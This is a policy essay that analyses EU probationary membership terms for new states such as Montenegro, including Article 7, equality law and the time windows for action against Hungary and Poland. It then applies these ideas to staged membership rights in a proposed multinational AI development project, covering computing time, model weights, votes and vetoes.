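Hungary and Poland joined the EU on 1 May 2004. A three-year probation period would have run until the end of April 2007, a ten-year period until April 2014 and a fifteen-year period until April 2019. Orbán returned to power in Hungary in May 2010, within the ten-year period but after the three-year one. The Law and Justice party, whose changes to the courts led to the Article 7 case against Poland, took office in November 2015, when only the fifteen-year period would still have been running.

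| Event | Date | 3-year window | 10-year window | 15-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary changes government | May 2010 | Closed | Open | Open |
| Poland changes government | November 2015 | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Commission begins Article 7 case against Poland | December 2017 | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Parliament begins Article 7 case against Hungary | September 2018 | Closed | Closed | Open |

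The old three-year window would have been useless in both Hungary and Poland. A ten-year window would have given the EU almost four years to act against Orbán's government, but it would have closed eighteen months before Law and Justice took office. Only the fifteen-year window the Commission originally proposed would have covered both changes of government.

Ireland's possible five-year extension might not have helped with Poland. It is unclear who would decide on an extension and on what grounds. If the EU had needed evidence of backsliding by April 2014, it would have found little in Poland, whose government was still on good terms with Brussels. An extension based on past conduct would miss a country that behaves well for ten years and then elects a different kind of government. If the EU could extend the period without such evidence, Montenegro would in effect face the fifteen years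 that Italy rejected.

A probation period also helps only if somebody acts before it ends. The Article 7 case against Hungary began more than eight years after Orbán returned to power. At that speed, a ten-year probation starting at Hungary's accession in 2004 would have ended unused, and a fifteen-year one would have had only seven months left. Governments and the Commission might have acted sooner with an easier procedure, since they knew how unlikely a unanimous finding under Article 7 was. They had early signs of trouble. In November 2012, well within the first ten years, the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for forcing older judges into retirement.

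A government that planned to weaken its courts could also wait for the window to close, although few politicians can plan ten years ahead. The more likely danger is that a new party wins power after it has closed. If Montenegro joins in 2028, the EU's power to suspend its vote would end in 2038, or in 2043 with the extension. It is also unclear whether a suspension imposed near the end of this period could continue beyond it, as measures under the internal-market and justice safeguards could.

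Even fifteen years might be too short to catch obstruction. Hungary had been a member for more than eighteen years when it vetoed aid to Ukraine following the Russian invasion of February 2022, so all three windows would already have closed.

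## Equality between members and the legal limits of probation

Opponents of the institutional safeguard in Montenegro object that earlier entrants faced nothing like it. As a legal argument, the objection runs as follows:

1. The EU treaties require equality between member states.
2. Probation gives new members fewer rights than old ones, or rights that are easier to take away.
3. An accession treaty may adjust the EU treaties but may not overturn their basic principles.
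4. Probation is therefore unlawful.

The argument's first three steps are largely right, but its conclusion does not follow, because equality in EU law has never meant identical treatment. It is harder to say how much unequal treatment EU law allows, and the Court of Justice has not decided this for a new member's vote.

### What the treaties require

Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists equality among the EU's values, but this equality is mainly about people. The full text, quoted in EU Law Analysis (2022), also mentions the rights of minorities and equality between women and men. So the article is a weak basis for a government's claim to equality.

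Since 2009, Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union has required the EU to respect "the equality of Member States before the Treaties". Mazur (2024), in *On the Verge of the Next EU Enlargement*, adds that the EU has no associate members and no separate class for founders, so old and new members have the same legal rights and obligations.

Article 4(2) must place some limit on what an accession treaty can contain. Equality "before the Treaties" can also be read more narrowly, to mean only that the treaties as written bind every state and that the same court applies them. The treaties already treat states differently in places. Denmark has opt-outs, and Germany's population counts for far more than Malta's in a Council vote. An accession treaty has the same rank as the founding treaties, so a clause on Montenegro's vote would itself be part of the law before which Montenegro is equal.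 But on this reading a treaty could deny Montenegro a vote for ever without infringing equality, and Article 4(2) would protect no state.

The second premise is plainly true if a newcomer has no veto. It is less obviously true if the newcomer has a full vote that the others can suspend, but the threat of suspension can still affect how its government votes. A minister who fears being accused of insincere cooperation may support a proposal that an older member's minister would reject.

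The third premise concerns Article 49, which lets the members and the applicant agree on the conditions of admission and on the treaty adjustments "which such admission entails". Governments negotiate these terms as sovereign states, so they might seem free to write whatever they like. Hillion (2007), in *Negotiating Turkey’s Membership to the European Union*, argues that they are not. In *Mattheus v Doego* (1978) the Court of Justice refused to say in advance what conditions an accession treaty could contain, but it described the procedure as having "well-defined limits". It did not name them. The Commission had proposed three in its submission to the judges:

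- Exceptions to EU law may last only for a limited time.
- Governments may adjust the treaties only where the accession makes it necessary.
- The adjustments may not depart from the principles that govern the Community, as the EU then was.

In 1991 the Court found a planned agreement with several non-member states incompatible with "the very foundations of the Community", which suggests it believes there are some principles that a treaty cannot override.

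This evidence is respectable but far from conclusive, because the three limits come from a party's argument rather than a judgment, and the 1991 agreement was not an accession treaty. Tezcan's doctoral thesis at Leiden, *Legal constraints on EU Member States as primary law makers* (2015), supports Hillion by comparing the EU treaties with the German and Indian constitutions, which protect their most basic features from arbitrary change. The comparison works only to the extent that the EU treaties are a constitution. Tezcan finds overwhelming agreement among EU lawyers that the treaties have become one, but accepts that they still have features of an ordinary international treaty.

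### Suspending the veto

The usual reply to the equality argument is that EU law allows unequal treatment if it is temporary, rests on a real difference and goes no further than necessary. Polish farmers lost a case on roughly this ground in 2007. Subotić also takes the limits on workers and the terms for Croatian shipyards as proof that EU law permits temporary distinctions between members.

Those precedents concerned jobs, payments and subsidies. Blockmans (2023), in *The legality of a temporal suspension of veto rights*, extends the reasoning to votes. He accepts that suspending newcomers' vetoes would treat them differently from existing members, but he calls equality between states a "constitutional" principle, not an absolute right. On his account, its untouchable core is equality before EU law, and a temporary difference in how states exercise their votes can be lawful if it serves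 a legitimate aim. He considers the suspension suitable and necessary for the aim of keeping the EU's institutions democratic and efficient as membership grows.

*Template 2.0 for Staged Accession to the EU* (Mihajlović, Blockmans and colleagues, 2023), the plan Blockmans was defending, proposes that new members should vote normally on everything the Council decides by majority, and count towards blocking minorities, but have no veto where the Council must decide unanimously. This limit would expire automatically after ten years at most, and the older members would have no say in whether the newcomer deserved its veto.

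The plan also has an emergency brake. If a new member declared that a decision threatened a vital national interest, the Council would not vote, and its president would look for a compromise. If that failed, the Council could refer the matter by qualified majority to the heads of government, who would decide unanimously. The draft clause does not make clear whether the new member's own leader could vote no. If so, the new member would keep a veto over whatever it cares about most and the restriction would be mild, but otherwise the brake would only delay the decision.

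Blockmans' claim about necessity is the most open to challenge of those he makes. A measure is hard to call necessary if a milder one would do, and one alternative, reducing every state's vetoes, treats them all alike. Andrew Duff, a former member of the European Parliament, proposes a way to do this in *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Any one government or national parliament can now prevent a subject from switching from unanimity to majority voting. Duff would let four fifths of the governments, representing two thirds of the population, make the switch. His reform needs a treaty change, and he complains that the European Council will not even appoint a group of experts to study the options.

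Existing members refuse the equal solution, so Blockmans' supporters can say it is unavailable. But the same governments would sign the accession treaty. They would be creating the necessity themselves and making the newcomer bear the burden.

The claim that the measure is suitable also has a gap. CEP, the Belgrade think tank that co-wrote the plan, defends it in *As POLITICO Reports*, which argues that new members could no longer block other candidates on their own. That is true in the Council, but a new member could still block an accession treaty, or a revision of the EU treaties, by failing to ratify it. Closing this gap would require a further promise, like the one the Commission has suggested about bilateral disputes.

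It is also not obvious what real difference between old and new members justifies withholding the veto from new ones. Polish farming differed from French farming in 2004 in ways that bore directly on farm payments, but Montenegro's veto is no more dangerous than Malta's. Blockmans mentions giving new ministers and officials time to learn how the EU institutions work, which might take a few years but hardly ten. Experience doesn't prevent disruptive vetoes either, since Hungary had been a member for eighteen years when it vetoed aid to Ukraine. Young and untested courts are a more convincing difference, but while they are a reason for a safeguard against backsliding, they are a poor reason for taking the veto from a country whose courts are working well.

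### Replacing Article 7 for one state

A proposal for suspending members' votes has met a different legal objection. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, proposed using Ukraine's accession treaty to introduce a new way of suspending the votes of states that breach the rule of law. An article in Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that using Article 49 to avoid the ordinary revision procedure in Article 48 would set back democracy in the EU, and that the new procedure would conflict with Article 7.

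The article's point also applies to Montenegro, though the article was not about that country. Article 7 protects member states by requiring a unanimous finding, and the Commission's safeguard would remove that protection from one state while keeping it for the rest.

Bruegel's plan would also have bound existing members, and it is hard to see how a new rule for France could be a condition of admitting Ukraine. A clause that binds only Montenegro fits the wording of Article 49 better, and because it has the same rank as Article 7, it can make an exception to that article. Awkwardly, this makes the more equal rule harder to put into an accession treaty. Hillion takes a more relaxed view of what such treaties can do. In *Making a success of EU enlargement* (2025), written for the Swedish research institute SIEPS, he says that future accession treaties could introduce institutional reforms,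 though he wants governments to use their existing tools properly first.

Giving new members a vote that can be suspended is therefore probably lawful if the power to suspend it has an end date, the treaty defines the grounds for suspension and a court can review each decision. The legal case for withholding the veto from the first day is weaker, because a new member would be denied it regardless of its conduct.

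### Turkey and the permanent safeguard

The EU went furthest in allowing unequal terms of membership in October 2005, when it opened accession talks with Turkey. The negotiating framework allowed for "long transitional periods, derogations, specific arrangements or permanent safeguard clauses" in areas such as the free movement of people, regional funds and farming. It defined permanent safeguard clauses as those "permanently available as a basis for safeguard measures".

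The EU would have had a permanent power to impose restrictions, but it might never have used it, or might have used it for six months and stopped. This differs from a ban, but also from a long temporary clause. Suppose Turkey had joined in 2015 and a Turkish nurse wanted to work in Vienna. Under the seven-year formula that applied to Poles, Austria would have had to admit her from 2022 at the latest. Under a permanent safeguard, the EU could have suspended her right to work there in 2022, 2040 or 2060.

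Hillion makes two arguments against this. The first is that discrimination by nationality contradicts a founding principle of the single market. A member state may exclude another member's citizen on grounds of public policy or security, but only because of that person's own conduct. The safeguard would let the EU exclude the nurse because of her nationality.

Hillion's other argument is based on EU citizenship, which Turks would acquire automatically on the day of entry. The Court has called it the "fundamental status" of member states' nationals, and it covers students and pensioners as well as workers. Hillion argues that a clause allowing the EU to withdraw the main benefit of citizenship from one nationality at any time would make EU citizens unequal.

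Tezcan uses the same clause as her test case and looks for limits in three places: the EU's constitutional foundations, the accession process, and Turkey's 1963 association agreement. The third is the most original. *Legal Constraints Flowing from the Accession Process*, the second part of her thesis, treats the rights Turkish nationals already have under the association agreement as a minimum that accession terms must respect. It would be odd if Turkey's accession left Turkish workers less secure than before. Tezcan agrees with Hillion, but this is not quite independent confirmation, since he supervised her thesis (Blockmans sat on the committee).

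Both arguments are strongest on the movement of people, where individuals hold the right. They are weaker for regional funds and farm payments, which go through governments, and weaker still for votes in the Council. Article 7 gives the EU a permanent power to suspend a state's vote, but few would say it breaches equality, since it applies to every member. A permanent safeguard against Turkey would have been objectionable because it was both permanent and aimed at a single country.

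These limits would be difficult to enforce. Hillion accepts that the Court of Justice cannot review the legality of an accession treaty once it is in force, because the treaty ranks with the EU's founding law. He suggests that before ratification an EU institution could ask the Court whether a treaty that withholds essential rights of membership is an accession treaty at all. Afterwards, the Court could interpret the clause narrowly, or annul a particular measure at the request of the Turkish government or of a person directly affected. More boldly, he suggests that a Turkish citizen challenging a measure could ask the Court to declare the underlying clause inapplicable. No accession treaty with Turkey has followed, so these options remain untested. For Montenegro, a lawsuit could more realistically challenge a decision to suspend its vote than the clause itself.

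### When temporary stops being temporary

No judgment sets a maximum length for a temporary exception. The Jacques Delors Institute calls exceptions for new members common but "strictly circumscribed". It says transition periods lasted until 1979 for the countries that joined in 1973, until 1988 for Greece, and until 1996 for Spain and Portugal, ten years after they joined.

One way to judge the length of a period is by what the EU decides during it. The EU adopts a long-term budget by unanimity about every seven years. The table shows the minimum number of these budgets that would fall within each period.

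| Length | Example | Long-term budgets decided | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Safeguard clauses since 2003 | 0 | The date |
| 7 years | Limits on workers | 1 | The date |
| 10 years | Template 2.0's limit on vetoes; Ireland's compromise on Montenegro | 1 | The date, though Ireland's version allows an extension |
| 15 years | The Commission's proposal of October 2026 | 2 | The date |
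| Open | Waiting to enter Schengen | No limit | The consent of the members inside |
| Permanent | The clause considered for Turkey | No limit | A treaty revision |

If a state had no veto for ten years, the members would adopt at least one budget that it could not block, and that budget could bind it for years after it gained a veto. The number of budgets adopted in that period would matter less if the newcomer instead had a vote that could be suspended, because it would take part in every decision as long as it kept its commitments.

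The length of probation also has to match the reason for it. Three years may be enough to find out whether a country inspects its slaughterhouses properly. Subotić thinks it "unduly short" for the rule of law, because backsliding can come later, as it did in Hungary and Poland. But this argument doesn't support any particular limit. Poland changed course after eleven years, and another country might do so after thirty. If the risk never goes away, it justifies a permanent power over all members, Austria and Portugal as well as Montenegro. To defend ten or fifteen years in particular, the Commission has to show that new institutions are most fragile early on, or that the EU needs the time to reform itself.

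A restriction imposed for the second reason is risky for the newcomer if it lasts until the reform is finished. CEP's *A Template for Staged Accession to the EU* (2021) allowed new members to move up to conventional membership only once the EU had found solutions to the problem of vetoes, so older members could have kept them waiting by doing nothing. The 2023 version replaced this condition with the ten-year limit. It points out that a fixed end keeps some pressure on the older members, because they know when the new members will gain vetoes.

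So how a restriction ends matters more than whether it lasts a few years longer or shorter, as Bulgaria and Romania found while waiting to join the Schengen area.

### Second-class membership

Terms can be lawful and still be unfair, and Blockmans explicitly leaves fairness out of his argument. Critics of his plan say that it creates second-class members. Subotić, who helped to write it, told DW that the goal was to reassure sceptical governments. Template 2.0 responds that the limit is short, ends automatically and would apply to every future entrant. *EU enlargement standoff*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, also calls for a legally binding end date, so that the lower status cannot become permanent.

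An end date means new members won't be on probation forever, but it doesn't make them equal in the meantime. If Montenegro joins in 2028 under the Commission's original proposal, its government's vote won't be as secure as Austria's until 2043, 15 years later.

Montenegro would have signed and ratified these terms. Some candidates have suggested something similar themselves. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an article in which the leaders of Albania and Serbia, Edi Rama and Aleksandar Vučić, offered to join the single market and the Schengen area first and to receive representation and veto rights later. A government that agrees to such terms prefers restricted membership to staying outside, but its consent doesn't show that the terms are fair, because nobody is offering it unrestricted membership.

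The comparison with older members is more damaging. Suppose that in 2033 Montenegro and a state that joined in 2004 both pass a law letting ministers dismiss judges. Under Ireland's compromise, a qualified majority could suspend Montenegro's vote, but one friendly government could block the suspension of the older member's. Yet both states have the same duty. In *Solving the Copenhagen Dilemma*, Kochenov and Dimitrovs describe a principle of "non-regression" that the Court of Justice has drawn from Articles 2 and 49, under which a member may not fall back from the values it had to respect in order to join. Statement's opinion article *EU's Hypocrisy Over Rule of Law and New Member States* accuses the older members of hypocrisy. Hillion makes much the same criticism in more measured terms in his paper for SIEPS, where he says that several existing members have regressed severely and that the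 EU institutions have failed to stop them.

Supporters of probation reply that it lets newcomers join sooner. Euronews (2026) reports that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg proposed tougher safeguards in June 2026, arguing that these would maintain the public support needed to ratify accession treaties in every member state. Subotić cites a survey in which 52% of EU citizens favoured further enlargement, but majorities in Germany, France, Austria, Czechia and Belgium opposed it. France must approve each accession treaty by referendum or by a three-fifths majority in parliament.

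If Montenegro must either join on probation in 2028 or wait until 2038 for the EU to reform itself, probation gives it ten more years of EU funds, open borders for its workers and votes on most legislation, which few governments would refuse.

Hillion argues in the SIEPS paper that governments which have opened accession talks must support them in good faith, including during ratification, as long as the candidate meets the conditions. On that view, a qualified candidate should not have to accept a weaker vote in order to join, and its gains should not be measured against exclusion. In 2007 he also warned that the prospect of ratification might create pressure for special clauses, and the five governments said something similar nineteen years later.

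The older members could remove most of the grievance by accepting the same suspension procedure for themselves. That would require a revision of Article 7, which any one of them could block.

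## Which rights a joint AI project could grant in stages

No group of states yet runs a joint project to build the most advanced AI models, so no government has had to settle the terms for admitting a new member to one. The closest example is a European laboratory that seven governments announced in December 2026. Larger projects have only been proposed, and the proposals differ widely on who could join and what voting rights they would have.

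### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to the French presidency's press release *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The states are preparing a public consortium, open to other states, that will pool their computing time and own a non-profit laboratory. The laboratory will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private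 sector on AI frontier research lab*.

EFAI is small for this field. Its first phase should bring together a little over €1 billion. *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint from the Brussels think tank CFG, estimates that a European laboratory able to work at the frontier would cost €30–35 billion over three years. (CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.) According to science-diplomacy.eu's *How to lobby for large international science projects*, European AI researchers in the association CAIRNE have campaigned for such a laboratory since 2018.

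The founders have not yet set the licences for EFAI's results, its models or the models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model run). A state considering joining in 2029 therefore can't know whether it would receive copies of the models or only be able to use them.

Other international efforts aim to regulate AI rather than build it. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

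### Who could join, and with what vote

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium with a world monopoly on developing advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most work as well as people can.) Member states would ban large training runs outside the consortium. Every state could join, because the ban works better the more states enforce it. But only selected researchers could work on the most advanced systems, and the consortium would check its results for danger before sharing them, even with member states. Hausenloy and colleagues think states would accept this because they would still share the economic benefits and be safer. They do not propose a voting rule.

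The research organisation Forethought presents *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) as work in progress, but its proposal is much more specific. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the supply of chips: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later. Companies could buy non-voting shares.

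The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty attached to the plan mentions only the two-thirds vote. States that join later could buy votes but would never have a veto, even if they all voted together, because the founders would hold 67% of the votes and could pass any major decision if they agreed.

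Forethought modelled the plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its earlier report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, left membership and voting shares to future work. Forethought's introduction to the series argues that giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions would make the project less bureaucratic and easier for the US government to accept.

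CFG would start the project with the EU, its close partners in the European Economic Area, and the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Switzerland's place is not certain, because the EU already keeps non-members out of some projects in strategic fields such as cyber security, according to Swissinfo. States that joined later could be full or partial members. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less, have no vote and take part only in lower-security work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Voting power could depend partly on how much each state had invested.

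CFG's tiers come closest of these plans to staged rights. But CFG sets no date or test for moving from partial to full membership, and it puts only research programme directors on probation, for three months. Forethought would sell shares to later entrants in stages, but the purpose is to pay for successive training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led project among allies that grows in phases from a pilot, but the phases apply to the project, not to its members' rights. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no stages.

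None of these plans takes its terms of entry from EU accession. CFG borrows its tiers from CERN. Its idea that an existing member, or "champion", should guide each applicant comes from a digital trade agreement that Singapore uses. Anyone applying the EU's experience would have to assemble a staged design from parts.

### Nine separate rights

An organisation can grant some membership rights without granting them all, as CERN does with its associate members. After Ireland became an associate member, its representatives could take part in Council meetings, its nationals could apply for limited-duration posts and its firms could bid for contracts, according to Control Design's *Ireland becomes associate member state of CERN*.

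A joint AI project could divide membership into at least nine rights. The last column of the table shows what comes from a proposal or an existing plan and what is inference.

| Right | Worth to the entrant | Harm from misuse | Can the project take it back? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models through a controlled service | Advanced AI without the cost of building it | Help with cyber-attacks or weapons; answers used to train a rival model | Yes | Withdrawal: Forethought. Rest: inference |
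| Computing time | Research too large for a university team | Training a dangerous model | Unused hours, yes; a model already trained and copied, no | Worth: EFAI's plans, in Libnanews. Rest: inference |
| Share of revenue | Income in proportion to investment | Money for a rival project | Future payments, yes | Worth: Forethought. Rest: inference |
| Posts for national researchers | Techniques that researchers bring home | Spying; use of the techniques in a rival project | The post, yes; what the researcher learned, no | Worth: CFG. Rest: inference |
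| Research results | Medical and other breakthroughs | Methods that make the largest models more capable | No | Worth and harm: Hausenloy and colleagues. Withdrawal: inference |
| Security information | Warnings about faults in models it uses | A guide for thieves and attackers | No, though the project can change its defences | Inference |
| Copies of model weights | A model that nobody else can switch off | Use without safeguards; further training; transfer to others | No | Inference |
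| Vote | A say in what the project builds and releases | Favours for national industry; release of a dangerous model | Yes, but not the effects of past decisions | Worth: Forethought. Favours and suspension: CFG. Rest: inference |
| Veto | Protection from the majority | Paralysis | Yes, if the holder cannot veto its removal | Inference |

A project that wanted a trial period would naturally start with the service, computing time and revenue, because it can stop providing them. It would grant complete copies of the weights last, if at all. The other rights are harder to place in this order because they have both safe and dangerous parts.

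### Services, computing time and money

With a controlled service, the model runs on the project's computers, and users send it questions and receive answers. The project can refuse certain subjects, limit the number of questions, keep records of use and cut a state off. Under Forethought's plan, even non-members would get this service cheaply, as long as they were "in good standing". They would lose that standing if they trained very large models without permission or launched cyber-attacks on members.

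CFG would publish less capable models openly, license the weights of riskier ones to selected firms, and offer the most dangerous only through the same kind of service. The models a newcomer could do the most harm with would therefore be the easiest to withhold from it. Access to openly published models couldn't be a benefit of membership, because a state could download them without joining.

The founders' power to withdraw the service protects them but makes the service less attractive to the entrant. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that middle-sized powers should build models together because foreign companies can restrict, degrade or end their service. It says defence planning and critical infrastructure should not rely on access that somebody else can revoke. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president,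 raised the same worry in December 2026, when she said the United States and China had restricted access to cutting-edge technology over the past year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. A state on probation would depend on the project much as it had depended on an American company. The project could reduce this problem by promising hospitals and power grids several months' notice before withdrawing service, while keeping the right to stop other uses at once.

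Computing time is equally easy to ration. EFAI's founders are considering 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, which equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. Abecassis and colleagues count 24,000 in Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany. The project can release the hours month by month and monitor how members use them, because, as Hausenloy and colleagues note, cloud providers already track the size of training runs.

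The risk of granting computing hours depends on how many a state gets. Forethought would require permission for any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations. A standard 2024 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that speed, EFAI's entire five-year allowance would come to about 7 × 10^26 operations, which is below the threshold, though newer chips could exceed it. One member's share would be far smaller. A project of EFAI's size could therefore give early entrants computing time with little risk, but a project thirty times larger would need to limit the size of each of their runs.

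A share of revenue is the least dangerous right to grant. Forethought's proposal would reserve 10% of the shares for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Suppose 150 countries with five billion people qualify and the project pays out $100 billion in a year. Montenegro, with 630,000 people, would receive about $33 million from the equal half and $0.6 million from the population half, a total of about $34 million, or $54 per inhabitant. The project could stop later payments, as the EU did with Hungary's funds, but it could hardly recover money already spent.

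Financial rights and control can be granted separately. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests letting investors around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, instead of creating an organisation that states join. A project of states could likewise give a new member income before giving it voting rights.

### Researchers and what they learn

Researchers sent to the project would take knowledge away with them, which is both a benefit and a danger. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists among CERN's strengths that scientists work there for a time and then go home with what they have learned, and CFG hopes for the same effect in AI. But someone who has helped to train an advanced model knows which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, and can use that knowledge in a rival laboratory after the post ends.

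Hausenloy and colleagues would screen researchers partly for security risks and conflicts of interest, and have them work in separate compartments so that each knew only part of the project. Researchers would also sign secrecy agreements and promise not to work on similar projects after leaving. These promises are weakest in the most serious case, when a researcher's own government wants the secrets, because it is unlikely to prosecute its citizen for bringing them home. Compartments protect secrets better because they limit what each researcher learns. A project could therefore open posts in applied or published work to a new member state's researchers during that state's first years of membership, and posts training the project's largest models later.

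Research results need the same kind of sorting. A new medicine costs almost nothing to share with one more country, and few people could misuse it. Other results could be dangerous to share even if they seem to improve safety. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method the consortium might find for getting the same abilities out of a smaller model. If the method became public, others could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. The project cannot take back such a result once a member has read it, so it can only withhold later ones.

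A project should treat warnings about dangerous faults in a model differently from details of its own defences, though both count as "security information". A newcomer that uses a model needs to know at once if tests reveal a dangerous fault in it, because withholding the warning would put everyone at risk. It needs to know how the project guards its buildings and networks only if it guards some of them itself. Forethought chose the five English-speaking countries as founders partly because they already have arrangements for exchanging sensitive information. A state from outside that group would probably have to show first that it could protect what it received.

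### Copies of the weights

A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a complete copy and enough computers can run the model without the project. They can usually also train away its refusals to give dangerous help, or pass the file to someone else. The project cannot take that copy back by a later vote. Granting membership rights separately matters most for access to the weights, because a state that has received them needs much less from the project afterwards.

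Suppose a state joins in 2029 with all nine rights, and in 2032 the project expels it for passing on technology. Its ministries lose the service the same day, its unused computing hours go to other members, and its payments and vote stop. But it still has copies of the 2032 models and researchers who know how the project made them. Without later versions, the state may fall behind within a few years. The copies may stay dangerous after they have lost their commercial value, because a model that could help design a weapon in 2032 could still do so in 2040.

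Forethought would try to avoid complete copies of the model weights. If the technology allows it, each of the nine founders would hold an encrypted part, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Members that joined later would not hold any part. A comment under *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests something similar and notes that Intelsat, by contrast, shared all its technical information.

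This protects the weights better in storage than in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run them, so the host country's government could try to seize a usable copy. Under Forethought's plan, half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States, so the leaders of every founding member would have a switch that can shut the data centres down. The switch would not disable a copy that had already been taken out of a data centre.

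A licence, as in CFG's middle stage, is weaker still. The recipient firm promises to use the weights only in certain ways, and a court may fine it if it breaks the promise, but by then the file may be on computers in several countries. A project that wanted to be able to withdraw rights later would have to treat the delivery of weights as permanent, however the contract was worded.

### The vote and the veto

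A vote matters more as the project becomes more powerful. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a global development project as possible but says it would need perhaps unprecedented coordination, and warns that a successful one could become powerful compared with any single member state. A vote might be a small state's only protection against a project it had helped to fund.

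CFG would let the project take measures against members ranging from temporary suspension of voting rights and restricted access to sensitive technology up to expulsion. Its examples of serious breaches are unauthorised technology transfer and "deliberate obstruction" of the project's mission. Investigators could often establish an unauthorised transfer from records of who copied what, but deliberate obstruction would be as hard to judge as whether a veto breaches the EU's principle of sincere cooperation.

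Suspending a member's vote doesn't undo the decisions it helped to pass. Forethought's list of major decisions includes the release of weights, and if a newcomer supplied the last votes needed for a release, suspending its vote later would not bring the weights back. So the project could also stage the vote by subject. A new member might vote from the first day on the budget and research priorities, which the others can revise a year later. It would vote on releasing weights or deploying a new model only after some years. The drawback for the newcomer is that, until then, it would have no vote on the decisions that could affect its citizens most.

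Withholding a veto would be easier, since these plans don't offer later entrants one. CFG requires a special majority of all full members and a separate one of the founders for strategic decisions, including expansion, though it leaves the threshold to negotiation. The founders therefore have a check that later full members lack. Under Forethought's plan, too, a late entrant would never reach the founders' position unless the members changed the rules when they replaced the interim treaty, no later than five years after AGI arrived or 2045, whichever came first. By contrast, even the fifteen-year probation that the Commission first proposed for Montenegro would end with equal rights.

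## Whether probationary membership would work for a joint AI project

Founders who wanted to copy the EU's probation for a joint AI project could argue as follows:

1. States want membership enough to accept fewer rights at first.
2. The project can detect it when a new member breaks the rules.
3. The project can hold rights back and grant them later, and it can withdraw rights it has already granted.
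4. Somebody whom both sides trust decides whether a state has broken the rules or earned promotion.
5. The existing members will promote a state that qualifies.
6. A trial period therefore protects the founders and still leads to equal membership.

The EU record supports the premises for some states and some kinds of breach. An AI project would also differ from the EU in ways that mostly make probation harder.

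### What entrants will accept

EU candidates have repeatedly accepted less than full membership. Polish farmers started at a quarter of full farm payments, the EU-8 agreed to limits on their workers they had at first rejected, and Montenegro's government is calm about a probation it may not negotiate. They had good reason to accept, because no one else nearby offers a market of 450 million people.

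A state that wants advanced AI has more alternatives. It can buy a service from a company, download a model, join another group of states or, if it is rich enough, build its own. The history of Intelsat, the satellite organisation, suggests that alternatives strongly affect the terms a state can get. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that their technology was not good enough, and settled for the best terms they could get. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and all later members together could never hold more than 17%.

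The limits on workers after 2004 diverted some Poles from Germany to Britain, and an AI project that kept states waiting could likewise divert those states to a rival. The Soviet Union launched its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it stayed small. A state refused today could turn to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts the organization's openness to all states with clubs of like-minded democracies. WAICO is a governance body rather than a laboratory, but states that meet there could decide to build models together.

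Diversion would also do more harm with AI than it did in the EU. A Polish bricklayer who went to London instead of Germany did Germany no harm, but a rival AI project might cut corners on safety to catch up. Forethought would reduce the temptation to compete by rewarding non-members that stopped training the most advanced models and excluding the others from AI-related trade. That may work, but the more the founders give non-members, the less they can offer a member on probation.

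A powerful entrant may refuse a trial. Forethought hopes that China will join after the founders, and keeps Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this more likely. China would then have no veto in a project that the United States largely controlled. Its government seems unlikely to also accept a year of inspections before it could vote on releasing a model. Poland had to accept the farm schedule despite its size because it had no other union to join, but China has its own laboratories. In October 2026, the best freely downloadable model for cyber tasks came from a Chinese company, Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

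*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt development rather than share it, would make the United States and China the first members of the governing council, with no probationary period for either. Other powerful states could join later.

Founders could offer a powerful entrant reciprocal stages, with each side opening its laboratories to inspectors as the other did. This would treat a powerfulState such as China better than a small one such as Montenegro, which is hard to defend as fair, though the founders may think it worse to have a rival outside the project. Ordinary probation suits states that want to join and could not easily build an alternative. These states are less dangerous as competitors, but their researchers can leak secrets as easily as anyone else's.

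### Breaches that an inspector can find

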